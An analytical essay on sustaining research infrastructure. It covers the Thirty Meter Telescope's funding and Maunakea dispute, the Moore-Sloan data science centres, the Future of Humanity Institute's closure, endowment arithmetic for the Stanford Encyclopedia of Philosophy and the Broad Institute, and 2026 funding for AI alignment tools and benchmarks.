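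Congress wanted both telescopes but did not provide money to build them. The statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, reproduced by Japan's national astronomical observatory (NAOJ), directed NSF to advance both immediately, "at no cost to the Federal Government". In April 2026, the administration again backed only the GMT in its next budget request. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*, reported that the administration expected the GMT to be finished without further NSF funds.

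Spain then offered money to build the telescope on La Palma, in the Canary Islands, where the TMT partners already had permits. In July 2026 its science ministry proposed €400 million, along with €600 million in loans. The Canary Islands' astrophysics institute, IAC (2026), announced in September that the partners had not reached the consensus they needed to accept. The TMT's chief of staff told Dayton (2026), in *TMT Doubles Down On Mauna Kea, Declines Spain's $1B Proposal*, that the partners could not agree on the financing structure. Most of the package was loans, which the partners would presumably have had to repay themselves because a telescope earns no income. Even with the loans, the project would have been about $1.1 billion short of the panel's estimate, though Spain's package would have been about enough under Honolulu Civil Beat's lower estimate.

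The partners' prospects in Hawaii improved soon afterwards. On 19 November, the University of Hawaii's regents amended their plan for the mountain to favour reusing old observatory sites over building on undisturbed land. On 2 December, NSF announced that the TMT would enter the final design phase after all. The agency said the partners were not asking it for money "at this time". It set quarterly milestones they must meet to stay in the phase, and passing the final review would not guarantee construction.

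### The case against building on Maunakea

Many Native Hawaiians regard Maunakea as sacred, and as an ancestor. For them, another huge telescope near the summit would be a desecration, whatever astronomers learned from it. The land belonged to the Hawaiian Kingdom before its overthrow in 1893, and the state now holds it in trust. Opponents argue that nobody should build there without Native Hawaiians' consent. They also have reason to distrust promises of good management, because Hawaii's state auditor found in 1998 that the university had not protected the mountain properly as the number of telescopes grew.

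If these objections are right, the partners should build somewhere else or not at all. Rent and school programmes cannot settle the matter unless the opponents change their minds.

The NSF panel reported that people who once protested against the telescope were now asking its team to stay in Hawaii, because of what the team's education work had done for their children and communities. But the panel had met the telescope's managers and NSF officials, so it probably heard this from the managers.

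The state is also transferring management of the mountain from the university to a new Mauna Kea Stewardship and Oversight Authority, which is due to take over by December 2029 (University of Hawaiʻi News, *UH regents amend Maunakea Master Plan to prioritize reuse of observatory sites*, 2026). The university still plans to have no more than nine working observatories there by the end of 2033.

Reusing an old site would disturb less new ground, but it would not satisfy people who object to any new telescope or who say that Native Hawaiians have not consented. Maui Now reported that the TMT partnership received a demand in June to stop pursuing construction (*Notice to Cease and Desist pursuit of TMT construction on Maunakea*, 2026). In November, Dayton warned that the regents' decision could bring more protests (*Thirty Meter Telescope Gets New Life With Hawaiʻi Regents' Vote*, 2026).

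### What caused the delay

The dispute over the site came first. In 2015 Hawaii's Supreme Court cancelled the original building permit because the state had approved it before hearing the opponents' evidence. The court upheld a new permit in 2018, and protesters blocked construction the next year. A lack of federal money did not cause that stoppage, since the partners had been ready to build without a promise from NSF.

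By 2024 the partners had committed $1.7 billion, more than the whole telescope was supposed to cost in the 2010s. They might have needed little from NSF if they had been able to build when they first tried, although the early estimates were probably too low. Independent evaluators for the astronomy survey thought construction would take 13 years, while the TMT's managers planned for ten. US consumer prices rose by about 70% between 2003 and 2024, so inflation alone would have raised $700 million to about $1.2 billion. Most of the increase to $3.9 billion therefore had other causes, and it is hard to tell how much came from the delay.

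NSF's budget became the main obstacle once the partners needed $1.6 billion from it. The agency's account for building large facilities had averaged $187 million a year over the previous decade, so the TMT would have taken more than eight years of that funding. Other projects would have had to wait, including an Antarctic research ship and new detectors for gravitational waves and neutrinos. The TMT's managers estimated that the final design alone would cost $144 million, which would come from the account that pays for astronomers' research grants. NSF had requested only $79 million for those grants in fiscal 2025.

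The GMT competed for the same money, and NSF advanced it first. The GMT's partners had promised $850 million, or 33% of its $2.6 billion cost, while the TMT's had promised 44%. However, the GMT's money was nearly all cash, which is more flexible than hardware. The TMT was not clearly less ready. The panel judged that both projects could enter final design, found no technical problem that would stop either, and thought the TMT's more traditional design carried relatively little technological risk.

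The clearest difference was the site. The GMT had land in Chile and no trouble with permits. The TMT's managers could not complete their final design until they knew where they would build, and the panel called their plan for losing access to Maunakea "inadequate". The GMT's managers had also planned more thoroughly for threats to the whole organisation, such as failing to raise money.

But the GMT has no federal construction grant, despite its good site. Physics World reported in 2025 that the telescope was 40% complete thanks to private funds, and the administration expects the project's backers to find the rest. The GMT probably moved ahead first because of its site, but NSF's limited budget has kept both telescopes from getting federal money for construction.

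### What waiting costs

The partners have to keep a team together while they wait. Cause IQ, which summarises American nonprofits' tax filings, lists 56 employees and $16.1 million of expenses for the TMT partnership in 2023. The partners have also paid the university $6.4 million in rent since 2015 for land they could not reliably reach. In 2026 the university agreed to reduce or suspend the rent.

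Rising prices probably cost much more than the partnership's own yearly spending. By the panel's estimate, the partners still needed to spend about $3.2 billion. If construction prices rise by 3% a year, each year of delay adds about $96 million, six times what the partnership spent in 2023. At that rate, Moore's entire $250 million would cover less than three years of price increases.

Waiting also weakens the founders' position in negotiations. NSF knows that much of the $700 million they have spent would be worth little without a finished telescope. The TMT's leaders told the panel they had no plan for continuing without NSF's money. The panel suggested that NSF should control at least half of the observing time, although it would pay only 41% of the construction cost. For the GMT, where NSF would pay about 62%, the partners had already agreed to divide observing time in proportion to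 what each side paid.

The terms have since worsened for the TMT. In 2024 its managers were asking NSF to pay the $144 million for final design. They now have to pay for that phase themselves, meet NSF's milestones, and hope that a later Congress will fund construction. The partnership had $231 million in assets in 2023, but some of that may be equipment rather than money it can spend on design.

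A founder can limit this risk by paying for design first and holding back construction money until the project has a secure site and a signed public commitment. Moore promised its $200 million before the partners chose Maunakea in 2009. Holding the money back would also have had a drawback, because the panel credited private investment with getting both telescopes ready for final design. Canada, Japan and India might also have been slower to promise mirrors and machinery if the founder had not yet committed to construction.

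## Absorption by universities: the Moore-Sloan data science centres and the Future of Humanity Institute

In 2013 the Moore and Sloan foundations began a project that gave $37.8 million over five years to New York University (NYU), the University of Washington and the University of California, Berkeley. Each university used its share to build up a centre for data science, which uses computing and statistics to learn from large amounts of data. The universities, which were likely to take over from the foundations, took part from the start, whereas the Moore Foundation has waited more than 20 years for the NSF to help pay for a telescope.

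All three Moore-Sloan data science centres still exist. Their universities readily took on the teaching that grew up around them, but were slower to pay for people who write research software or help other scientists with their data. Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from hiring or raising funds, and the institute closed in 2024.

### What the foundations paid for

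Joshua Greenberg of the Sloan Foundation said the aim was to "change the culture of universities" (Pérez, 2013, *An ambitious experiment in Data Science*). Universities mostly promote people for publishing papers, so a biologist who spent two years writing software for other biologists could damage her career. The foundations wanted universities to create good jobs for people like her.

Each university received about $12.5 million, or $2.5 million a year. The University of Washington said its share would mainly pay the salaries of five data scientists, four postdoctoral fellows and four part-funded research scientists in other departments. NYU hired independent research fellows for one to three years, along with a few software engineers. Berkeley funded a group of research scientists for five years and shared the cost of more junior fellows with other departments.

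Much of the centres' work was useful beyond their three campuses. They reported more than 200 software products between 2015 and 2017, and Berkeley's staff helped maintain NumPy, a basic tool for scientific computing in Python.

The foundations looked for universities that already wanted to change. They approached 15, visited six and chose the three that seemed most committed. One of these, the University of Washington, showed its commitment by providing permanent funding. Xconomy's *Big Data Grant from Moore, Sloan Aims to Make Pi-Shaped Scientists* reported in 2013 that a department could split the cost of a new professor with the university's data science centre. In return, these professors generally spend half their teaching and half their service work on data science for the wider campus.

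The end date was clear too. The Sloan Foundation first funded Berkeley for three years, then gave it $1.1 million in 2016 for what it expected to be the final two years. Even so, in May 2018 it was still unclear whether the university would pay for any of the centre's staff, so Berkeley had evidently not promised to keep them.

### What replaced the grant

The foundations hired the research firm Abt Associates to evaluate the programme. *Evaluation of the Moore-Sloan Data Science Environments* (Katz, 2019) draws on 132 interviews and three rounds of visits. Abt stopped collecting data in May 2018, so the report is a better guide to the centres' plans than to what happened after the grant. Abt also made most of the changes to the report that the centres' leaders suggested. Still, the report describes the centres' finances in specific terms that are not very flattering to Berkeley.

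| Centre | Money expected to replace the grant, May 2018 | Position in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington: eScience Institute | About $1.75 million a year from the state and the university | Runs seminars, advice sessions and joint research projects |
| NYU: Center for Data Science | Tuition, university money and research grants | Has about 1,000 students and is becoming a tenure-granting department |
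| Berkeley: Institute for Data Science | Company support and research grants, with no permanent university money secured | Belongs to a new college and still has to raise money |

Washington had a head start because its institute opened in 2008 with $1 million a year from the state legislature. Further university money had brought the total to about $1.75 million a year by 2018. *Creating Institutional Change in Data Science*, a paper the three Moore-Sloan centres wrote in about 2017, gives the total as $2 million. The new permanent money was therefore between $750,000 and $1 million a year, or 30 to 40% of what the foundations had been giving. Katz thought the total would cover most of the institute's staff and programmes.

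The Washington Research Foundation gave the institute $9.3 million in 2014, a gift Katz attributes directly to Moore and Sloan's decision to choose Washington. The university presented it as adding to the Moore and Sloan money (University of Washington's *$9.3 million to UW eScience Institute from Washington Research Foundation*). The gift paid for renovations, postdocs and the start-up costs of new professors.

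To save money, the eScience Institute planned to stop paying for postdocs itself and considered replacing some full-time data scientists with researchers whose salaries it would share with departments. It still has data scientists, and its recent project reports name two of them. In December 2026 it was offering advice on machine learning and AI-assisted programming. It also thanks Moore and Sloan among its sponsors but gives no dates or amounts, so it may be referring to old grants.

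NYU relied more on tuition. Its centre already offered a master's degree, which by 2017 attracted nearly 2,000 applications for about 100 places. Katz thought tuition and some university money could support most or all of the staff the grant had paid for. The provost had also approved long-term support for two research engineers.

NYU also tied its research support more closely to teaching. The centre had been giving teams up to $25,000 to hire a graduate student or postdoc for a semester. In 2018 it replaced these grants with summer projects for master's students. Most professors turned out to need fairly basic help, which the students could provide while learning.

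Kyle Cranmer, a physicist, took over the NYU programme in late 2018 and set out to keep its most successful parts going, according to the NYU Center for Data Science. He launched a pilot service to lend software and statistics experts to researchers across the university, with preference given to projects that had grants. The center lists the service's projects up to spring 2021 and none after that. It is hard to tell whether the work continued elsewhere in the university.

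The outcome for teaching is much easier to see. NYU's Center for Data Science now has about 650 undergraduates, 300 master's students and 60 doctoral students, according to its *Pioneering Data Science Education and Research*. In November, NYU (2025) announced that the centre would become a department with the power to grant tenure, inside a new school of mathematics, computing and data science.

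Berkeley's centre probably changed its university the most and got the least money in return. Its staff helped develop an introductory course that was expected to enrol 2,000 students in 2017–2018. In 2016 the provost agreed to assign about two dozen faculty posts to data science. The university then created a new division for the subject, but Katz could not establish whether it would fund the centre.

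The centre expected $350,000 a year from Siemens and State Street and another $100,000 from a donor, which together would replace 18% of the foundations' money. Its researchers reported nearly $83 million in new grants in 2017, but this counted the full value of awards lasting several years, and the money was for the researchers' own projects. Some research scientists were moving onto grants for Jupyter and NumPy that covered part of their salaries. Fernando Pérez, Jupyter's co-founder, got a tenure-track job in the statistics department in 2017.

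In 2024, UC Berkeley's *BIDS Executive Director (0379U) Job 66626* still listed seeking funding and ensuring the centre's "ongoing sustainability" among the director's duties. By 2025 the centre was part of the College of Computing, Data Science and Society (UC Berkeley's *Program Analyst (7398) Job #82113*). The centre houses an office that supports open software across the campus (Berkeley OSPO's *OSPO Leadership Group Winter Meeting 2025* (2025)).

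The centre has enough money to help fund another organisation's infrastructure. In October 2025 it became the first paying member of 2i2c, which runs Jupyter services. Holdgraf, in *BIDS joins as 2i2c's first premier member organization*, called this an important step towards making 2i2c sustainable, but did not say how much the centre was paying.

### Why universities take on teaching first

A master's programme with 100 students each paying $30,000 a year would bring a university $3 million annually, more than each centre got per year from Moore and Sloan. Some of that has to pay for teaching, but the three centres reported that master's degrees in data science "can easily be made self-sustaining". A university can also withhold a degree from anyone who doesn't pay, which it can't do with open software. The centres chose not to charge for short consultations because the researchers who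 needed help often had no money for it.

Like arXiv, research software mostly benefits people at other institutions. Suppose an engineer costs a university $200,000 a year and maintains a tool worth $2 million a year to scientists around the world. If 2% of those scientists work at the university, it gets a benefit worth $40,000 a year. A dean who considers only her own university will let the engineer go, even though the tool is worth ten times what he costs.

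The dean may not even know what impact a tool has had. Katz tried to measure the impact of 234 tools but could do so only for those whose developers had published papers about them, which was on average about a third. Tools whose impact is unknown are much harder to defend in a budget meeting than student numbers or tuition income.

Universities also know how to employ teachers, because a new professor fits into an existing system of titles, pay and promotion. In about 2017 the centres were still trying to get "data scientist" recognised as a formal job title, and they had to compete with technology companies for staff. Some of Washington's data scientists told Katz that they saw no clear route to promotion even if their jobs became permanent. *Career Paths and Prospects in Academic Data Science* (Geiger, Mazel-Cabasse and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of people at all three centres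 and recommends ways for universities to support these careers.

The centres argued that they cost very little, since each needed a few million dollars a year, while a large university might spend $50 million to $100 million on its library and as much again on computing. But the library is already in the university's budget, and money for a new centre has to be taken from another group.

Washington shows that a university will sometimes pay for research staff. Its data scientists helped people in many departments on their own campus, so the university got much of the benefit. Washington is therefore a weaker precedent for a service whose users are mostly elsewhere. NYU's success may also be hard to repeat, because data science was unusually popular with students and employers, and few research databases could support themselves by starting a degree.

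### How the Future of Humanity Institute closed

The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It studied threats to humanity's survival and other very long-term questions, and helped start the field of AI alignment. Its researchers were among the first to write about superintelligent AI in academic journals, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

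The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. According to FHI's closing statement, the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

A freeze like this can close an institute that still has money, because donors give to the university, and the institute can hire only if the university accepts the gift and employs the staff. An institute of 25 people that loses a fifth of its staff each year and cannot replace them will have about ten left after four years, and will find it harder to show that it deserves to continue.

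People disagree about why the faculty acted. The institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". Anders Sandberg, one of its researchers, wrote its final report and warned that his account would be biased and incomplete (Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*). He accepts in the report that the institute might have survived with more effort on university politics and its relations with the faculty, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate but his institute couldn't survive*. This is probably the most credible part of the institute's account, since the institute is admitting its own failing.

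Oxford has said much less. It told Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, that it regularly considers how best to organise its research and had decided to close the institute as a result. The statement contains almost nothing about what the faculty objected to. There may have been good reasons that Oxford did not give publicly. A faculty that employs people on a donor's money is responsible for them if the donor leaves, and it may not want an institute with its own priorities to outgrow the rest of the department.

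The freeze also makes it impossible to know how much more donors would have given the institute, or whether it would have been enough. They were probably willing to give more, since a ban on fundraising would have had little purpose otherwise.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of the institute, had already become independent, so the faculty's decision did not close it.

### How much permanence a host gives

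A host is most useful when a project is new. It can pay staff, sign contracts and accept grants from the first day, and its name reassures donors and recruits. Some of the benefits it offers are hard to buy separately. NYU, for example, gave its data science fellows university housing, which they considered a major attraction of a job in New York.

A project may not last ten years even if its host university lasts for centuries. Oxford is one of the oldest universities in the world, but its age did not protect the Future of Humanity Institute. A project's survival depends on whether the people who control its budget and contracts continue to want it.

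A centre seems to benefit when several parts of the university want it. Washington's institute had an 11-person executive committee that included professors from eight departments in four schools. It managed money from several sources together and worked in a former library space that belonged to no department. A single hostile dean would have had to argue with many colleagues. The Future of Humanity Institute, by contrast, answered to one faculty. Berkeley's centre, which was also independent of departments and had many supporters on campus, shows that broad support does not guarantee money.

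A foundation can ask the host for more protection before it makes the first grant. The host could agree in writing to give two years' notice of a closure or hiring freeze, and to let the project take its name, data and unspent money to a new host. arXiv was able to leave Cornell because the university supported the move, but a project with a hostile host would need these rights agreed in advance.

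These rights matter more for a shared facility than for a group of philosophers like the Future of Humanity Institute, whose researchers could take their ideas to other jobs. If a university closes a database, it may still own the servers and hold the agreements under which other people supplied the data. Users may then have to wait while a new host negotiates for both.

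## Permanent endowment: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and the Broad Institute

A university has less reason to drop a project that has its own income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (SEP), a free online reference work, began raising an endowment in 2004 so its editors could stop applying for grants. In 2008 the philanthropists Eli and Edythe Broad pledged $400 million to endow the Broad Institute, a genomics laboratory they had started with Harvard and MIT as a ten-year experiment.

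The encyclopedia's fund was supposed to cover all its costs. It paid nearly three-quarters of them in 2007–2008 but only about a third by 2015, and Stanford University paid most of the rest. The Broads' endowment is about a hundred times as large, but its yearly return would pay for only a small part of a large laboratory's work.

### How much capital it takes

An endowment can last indefinitely if each year's return pays that year's bill and leaves enough to keep up with rising costs. Call the capital E, the yearly cost c, the yearly return r and the growth rate of the cost g, with both rates measured after inflation. The fund earns rE in a year. It has to pay c, and it also has to grow by gE to be ready for next year's larger bill. So rE = c + gE, which gives:

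E = c / (r − g)

Suppose a facility costs $3 million a year and its endowment earns 4% a year after inflation. If costs rise only with inflation, the founder needs to give $75 million. If they rise 1% a year faster than inflation, the founder needs to give $100 million. If costs grow as fast as the fund's return, no endowment is large enough to cover them permanently.

A fixed-term fund is cheaper because the founder lets it run down to zero. To pay a bill of c that is due in t years, the founder needs only c / (1 + r)^t today, since the money earns a return in the meantime. Adding up the bills for T years gives:

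F = c(1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r

| Capital needed to pay $3 million a year | If the fund earns 4% | If it earns 3% |
|---|---|---|
| For ever, costs growing 1% a year above inflation | $100 million | $150 million |
| For ever, steady costs | $75 million | $100 million |
| Ten years, steady costs | $24.3 million | $25.6 million |
| Five years, steady costs | $13.4 million | $13.7 million |

If a founder expects a 4% return and gets 3%, a permanent fund needs a third more capital than planned, while a ten-year fund needs only 5% more. Early losses are also dangerous. If the $75 million fund lost a quarter of its value in its first year, its trustees could keep it permanent by cutting annual spending from $3 million to $2.25 million. If they kept spending $3 million, the money would run out after about 35 years.

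### How the encyclopedia raised its fund

The SEP went online in 1995 with two entries, on Turing machines and the philosopher Gottlob Frege. According to Weinberg's *The SEP* (2026), the encyclopedia had nearly 1,800 entries by 2023, and in November the New Yorker published a profile of it.

Volunteers write and review the entries, which makes the encyclopedia cheap to run. Its budget for 2008–2009 was $214,050, according to a case study by Ithaka S+R (2015) based on interviews from 2008 and 2009. Nearly all of this paid for the equivalent of two full-time staff. The SEP had about 1,000 entries then, and authors are supposed to revise each one about every four years, which comes to about 250 revisions a year. Paying $1,000 for each revision would have more than doubled the SEP's costs and the endowment it needed.

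Federal agencies were the main early funders of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which lists about $1.8 million in grants between 1998 and 2008, mostly from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) and the National Science Foundation. Edward Zalta, the founding editor, called writing grant proposals every two years "kind of an iffy thing". In 2002, an NEH officer suggested that he plan for the long term.

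Private foundations helped with the planning and fundraising. The Mellon Foundation gave $43,000, which paid for a business consultant who advised the editors to work with groups of libraries. The Hewlett Foundation gave $190,000, part of which paid for a fundraising consultant. Together, the two grants came to only slightly more than the cost of running the encyclopedia for a year.

The editors expected to need $200,000 a year and assumed the fund would pay out 4.8% of its value each year. They set a target of $4.125 million, which would produce $198,000 a year.

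| Source | Target | Raised by the end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic libraries | $2.5 million | $1.8 million |
| NEH matching grant | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Private donors, through Stanford | $1.125 million | $1.125 million |
| Total | $4.125 million | $3.425 million |

The NEH's exit as a funder went well. It gave $1 for every $3 that others contributed. The match cost it about as much as three more years of grants at its 2003–2005 rate, and the encyclopedia lists no NEH grant that ran beyond 2008.

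The editors asked each library for a single payment, which it could spread over three years. American universities with a doctoral programme in philosophy would pay $15,000, those with a master's programme $6,000, and those with only a bachelor's degree $3,000. The doctoral rate equals what arXiv's largest users now pay every three years. Libraries could rarely make donations, but they could pay membership dues, so Indiana University's libraries hosted an association for them to join. Indiana University Libraries' *SEPIA* lists slightly higher rates for American and Canadian libraries and lower ones for most other countries, down to $315 in Africa.

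### What the libraries got in return

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Open Letter to Librarians* sets out the main promises to libraries. If the encyclopedia closes, Stanford will return the libraries' money along with any unspent interest and growth, minus a small processing fee. If the encyclopedia moves to another institution, the money will go with it. Member libraries can download its archives and may publish them if the project ends. When a member library's readers visit the site, the site displays a banner thanking the library.

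The editors advertised the first promise as a "money-back guarantee" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why Should Libraries at Small Colleges or Public Universities Support the SEP?*). It addressed librarians' fear of paying for something that might soon disappear. But libraries could read the same entries without paying, so they still had an incentive to free ride. Some librarians told the editors they did not want to pay for something anyone could read for free.

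The guarantee is also weaker than an assurance contract, under which the libraries would have got their money back when the campaign missed its target. Stanford owed them nothing because the encyclopedia stayed open.

The same terms partly protect the encyclopedia from its host. Stanford can't close it and keep the libraries' money, and the editors wouldn't have to leave that money behind if they moved. But the published terms don't cover a hiring freeze, which is how Oxford's philosophy faculty weakened the Future of Humanity Institute.

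By the end of 2008, nearly 600 institutions had contributed an average of less than $3,000 each, partly because libraries in many countries paid lower rates. Few joined after that. In NISO's *The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy Experience*, the editors suggested that the economic downturn was partly to blame. They also wrote that the shortfall had grown from $700,000 to $1 million because the campaign had not finished on time. At a payout of 4.8%, the missing $1 million would have provided $48,000 a year.

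The editors then created a society for individual readers. Members pay $5 to $25 a year and can download neatly formatted copies of the entries. Their dues at first covered 5 to 10% of the budget.

### Why the fund now covers less

In 2008–2009 the encyclopedia expected $160,000 from its endowment and $56,000 from Stanford. By 2015 around a third of the budget came from the library fund, 60% from Stanford and the rest from individual members, according to Quartz's *This free online encyclopedia has achieved what Wikipedia can only dream of*. The two years' figures may not be comparable, because Quartz may have left out income from private gifts or counted technical help that the earlier budget omitted.

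Even so, the encyclopedia had outgrown its original budget. Its paid staff rose from 1.95 full-time positions in 2008–2009 to 2.75 in January 2014, according to its *Open Letter to Professional Scholars*. The number of entries grew by about 4% a year between 2009 and 2023, and every new entry has to be kept up to date.

The target had allowed for no growth in costs beyond inflation. If costs had grown 4% a year faster than inflation and the fund had earned a steady 4.8%, the formula would have required $25 million, about six times the target. That figure overstates the problem, because the number of philosophical topics is limited and the encyclopedia's software automates much of the work. But even a small service can become more expensive to run when people want more of it.

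Zalta told Quartz that the encyclopedia's "grant application days are over" and that it was "practically self-sufficient" as long as it did not grow too fast. It no longer needed to apply for grants, but was self-sufficient only if Stanford's contribution counted as its own income.

That contribution is exposed to the same market losses as the encyclopedia's endowment, because Stanford invests that endowment alongside its own. Stanford's endowment lost 20 to 30% of its value in the second half of 2008. The university bases payouts on an average over several years, which reduces the effect of a short crash, but a long slump would reduce both the encyclopedia's payout and Stanford's ability to make up the difference.

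Stanford has since had other financial trouble. In 2025 it announced a $140 million cut to its general funding and laid off 363 people, citing federal policy, according to KQED's *Stanford University Lays Off 363 Employees, Citing Trump Cuts*. Stanford University (2026) reported that by June 2026 its provost was no longer considering further cuts. If Stanford still pays 60% of the encyclopedia's budget, a 10% cut to its contribution would reduce that budget by 6%.

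The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is still adding to its capital. It puts ordinary donations into an endowment account and spends the yearly payout. A 2022 gift from a company, O.C. Tanner, has its own fund.

### From experiment to endowment at the Broad Institute

The Broads waited to see results before endowing their institute. They gave $100 million to launch it in 2004 and another $100 million a year later, according to Harvard University (2013). The plan was to test for ten years whether large, early philanthropic bets and collaboration between institutions could speed up biomedical research.

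In September 2008, less than five years into what MIT News called a ten-year "venture" experiment, the Broads pledged $400 million to turn it into a permanent organisation. Broad Institute's *Eli and Edythe L. Broad announce $400 million endowment* described the experiment as a resounding success. The institute was hardly a neutral judge, but the Broads had already given $200 million and could have stopped there if they had been disappointed. Instead, they backed the institute's opinion with twice as much.

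The institute became an independent nonprofit on 1 July 2009 and received the first $100 million of the endowment that day (Broad Foundation, *World’s Leading Genomic Medicine Institute Accepts First $100 Million Installment*, 2009). Until more arrived, a 4% return on it would have provided only $4 million a year.

At 4%, the full $400 million would provide $16 million a year and could do so indefinitely. The Broads' first two gifts, which totaled half as much, averaged $20 million a year over the planned ten years. If the $400 million had also been a ten-year fund, it could have paid about $49 million a year.

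The Broad Institute spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year, far more than $16 million, and federal grants are one of its main sources of income. For a laboratory with an annual budget of $500 million, $16 million would cover about 3% of the budget. Covering all of it at a 4% return would take an endowment of $12.5 billion.

The endowment can still make the institute more independent. If the donors do not restrict the income, the institute can use it to pay scientists between grants or start work that no agency will fund yet. At $200,000 a person, $16 million would employ 80 people.

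A $400 million endowment would give limited protection against large federal cuts. Suppose the $500 million laboratory gets $200 million a year from federal agencies. A 10% cut would cost it $20 million a year, more than the endowment earns. If the donors let the laboratory spend the capital, the endowment could replace that money for about 41 years. If all the federal money disappeared, the endowment could replace it for only about two years, with nothing left for the laboratory's other needs.

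An endowment of a few million dollars can cover much of the cost of a small service like the encyclopedia, especially if volunteers do most of the work. A large laboratory that wanted to fund itself the same way would need more money than most foundations have.

An endowment allows a founder to leave, but the Broads kept giving after they endowed the institute. In 2013, as it began its second decade, they gave another $100 million, which brought their total to $700 million.

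### The case against perpetuity

A permanent endowment ties up a lot of money. A foundation with $75 million could endow the $3 million facility from the earlier example or support three such facilities for ten years each.

The foundation could also put $24.3 million of the $75 million into a fixed-term fund that pays for one facility for ten years. If it invested the remaining $50.7 million at 4% a year after inflation, it would have $75 million again in today's dollars when the ten years ended. It could then endow the facility if it was still useful, or spend the money on something better. As long as the returns are the same, this costs the foundation no more than endowing the facility now.

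This flexibility means the facility's staff can't be sure of their jobs after the tenth year. A new board may prefer a new cause even if the facility is doing well. The foundation could reduce that risk by placing the $50.7 million in a trust and letting an outside panel decide whether to release it to the facility.

A permanent income may also leave managers with little reason to listen to their users. One librarian asked Zalta what would keep the encyclopedia good if libraries could not cancel their subscriptions in protest. He pointed to its subject editors, an advisory board of Stanford philosophers, and the university's dean of research, to whom the encyclopedia reported. The editors had also offered libraries seats on a governing board, but only once the libraries met their fundraising goal, and the libraries had not met it by 2010.

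The encyclopedia's volunteers may provide a stronger check. Philosophers write for it without pay partly because their colleagues read and respect it. If its quality fell, many would presumably stop, and the endowment could not pay for replacements. A database run entirely by paid staff would lack this check, so its founder might do better to endow only part of the cost. The managers would then have to keep persuading somebody to pay the rest.

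Ithaka S+R noted that in an emergency, a free, endowed service cannot quickly get more money from the people who value it, whereas a subscription service can raise its prices.

The purpose of an endowment can also become obsolete. Macmillan published a major encyclopedia of philosophy in 1967, and its successors appeared about 30 years later. If a donor had endowed the 1967 work on condition that it remain a set of printed books, its trustees might still be printing it today. They would have been free to move it online if the donor had instead asked for a reliable and current guide to philosophy.

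Broad wording does not help if nobody needs the service any more. The encyclopedia's refund clause specifies where the libraries' money would go if the project ended, but it does not require anyone to consider whether the project should end. The staff may be best placed to judge that, but their jobs depend on the project continuing.

A sunset clause forces a review by ending the endowment on a set date unless an independent panel renews it. Good staff may leave as the date approaches, and users may look for alternatives, so plenty of notice would help. If the panel decided to close the facility, which costs $3 million a year to run, the trustees could set aside $13.4 million of its $75 million endowment to keep it open for five more years and release the other $61.6 million immediately.

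## Alignment infrastructure: what it is, who pays and what has changed hands

An endowment suits an encyclopedia because most entries stay useful for years. But software for testing AI models needs constant repair. In autumn 2025, the maintainers of one of the main libraries of tests were asking small donors for $50,000 to keep working through November.

Alignment researchers test models for behaviour such as deceiving users, study the models' internal computations, and look for ways to train models to pursue the goals people intend.

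### What it costs to keep

Benchmarks and datasets, which researchers use to compare models, are usually the cheapest infrastructure to maintain. The main expenses are corrections and a website, at least until models can answer every question and someone has to write harder ones. The EvalEval Coalition, which has 400 members, built a common format for recording test results. Without one, a model can get different scores on the same benchmark because nobody recorded the testing conditions. The coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard of results, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

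Open software costs more because engineers have to keep fixing it. Inspect Evals is a free library of ready-made tests that run on Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The nonprofit Arcadia Impact used to maintain the library under contract to the institute. It asked for enough money to employ the equivalent of three full-time staff from September to November 2025, but expected £53,000, enough for 1.2. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, an appeal on the funding site Manifund, said another $50,000 would bring the budget to £90,000 and pay for all three. At that rate, the library would cost £360,000 a year, or about $490,000.

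Training programmes are more expensive. MATS, which prepares people for careers in AI safety, started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and has a few dozen employees. At $150,000 each, 36 employees would cost $5.4 million a year, not counting support for the trainees. Forums can be cheaper. Founders Pledge gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that runs groups in which about 130 organisations coordinate their work on AI policy and biosecurity.

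Hosted access lets researchers study a large model's internals without owning the machines that run it. The publicly funded National Deep Inference Fabric offers this for open models. Somebody has to pay for both the machines and the engineers for as long as the service runs.

Many alignment experiments also need their own computing. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, running a server with eight of them nonstop for a year costs about $140,000, and one large experiment may need many servers. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* lists other things that testers need, such as a safe place to run untrusted code and a way to track calls to model providers. According to the institute, every team that attempts serious testing builds much of this from scratch.

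### Who pays in 2026

Most of the money for AI safety comes from a few private funders. The figures below are rough estimates from August 2026. They include funding for policy work as well as alignment research, and may count some money twice.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
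| OpenAI Foundation | – | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Total | $535 million | $1.75 billion |

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient gave more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million. The letter doesn't give a total for AI, but the technical safety figure is consistent with a total of $400 million, since Coefficient also pays for policy work and training.

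The $1 billion forecast is less certain. In March, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because it would rather build up organisations that can use much more money later. By May, its AI teams were telling job applicants that they expected to give away about $1 billion that year. The May forecast is more recent, but it was part of an effort to attract staff.

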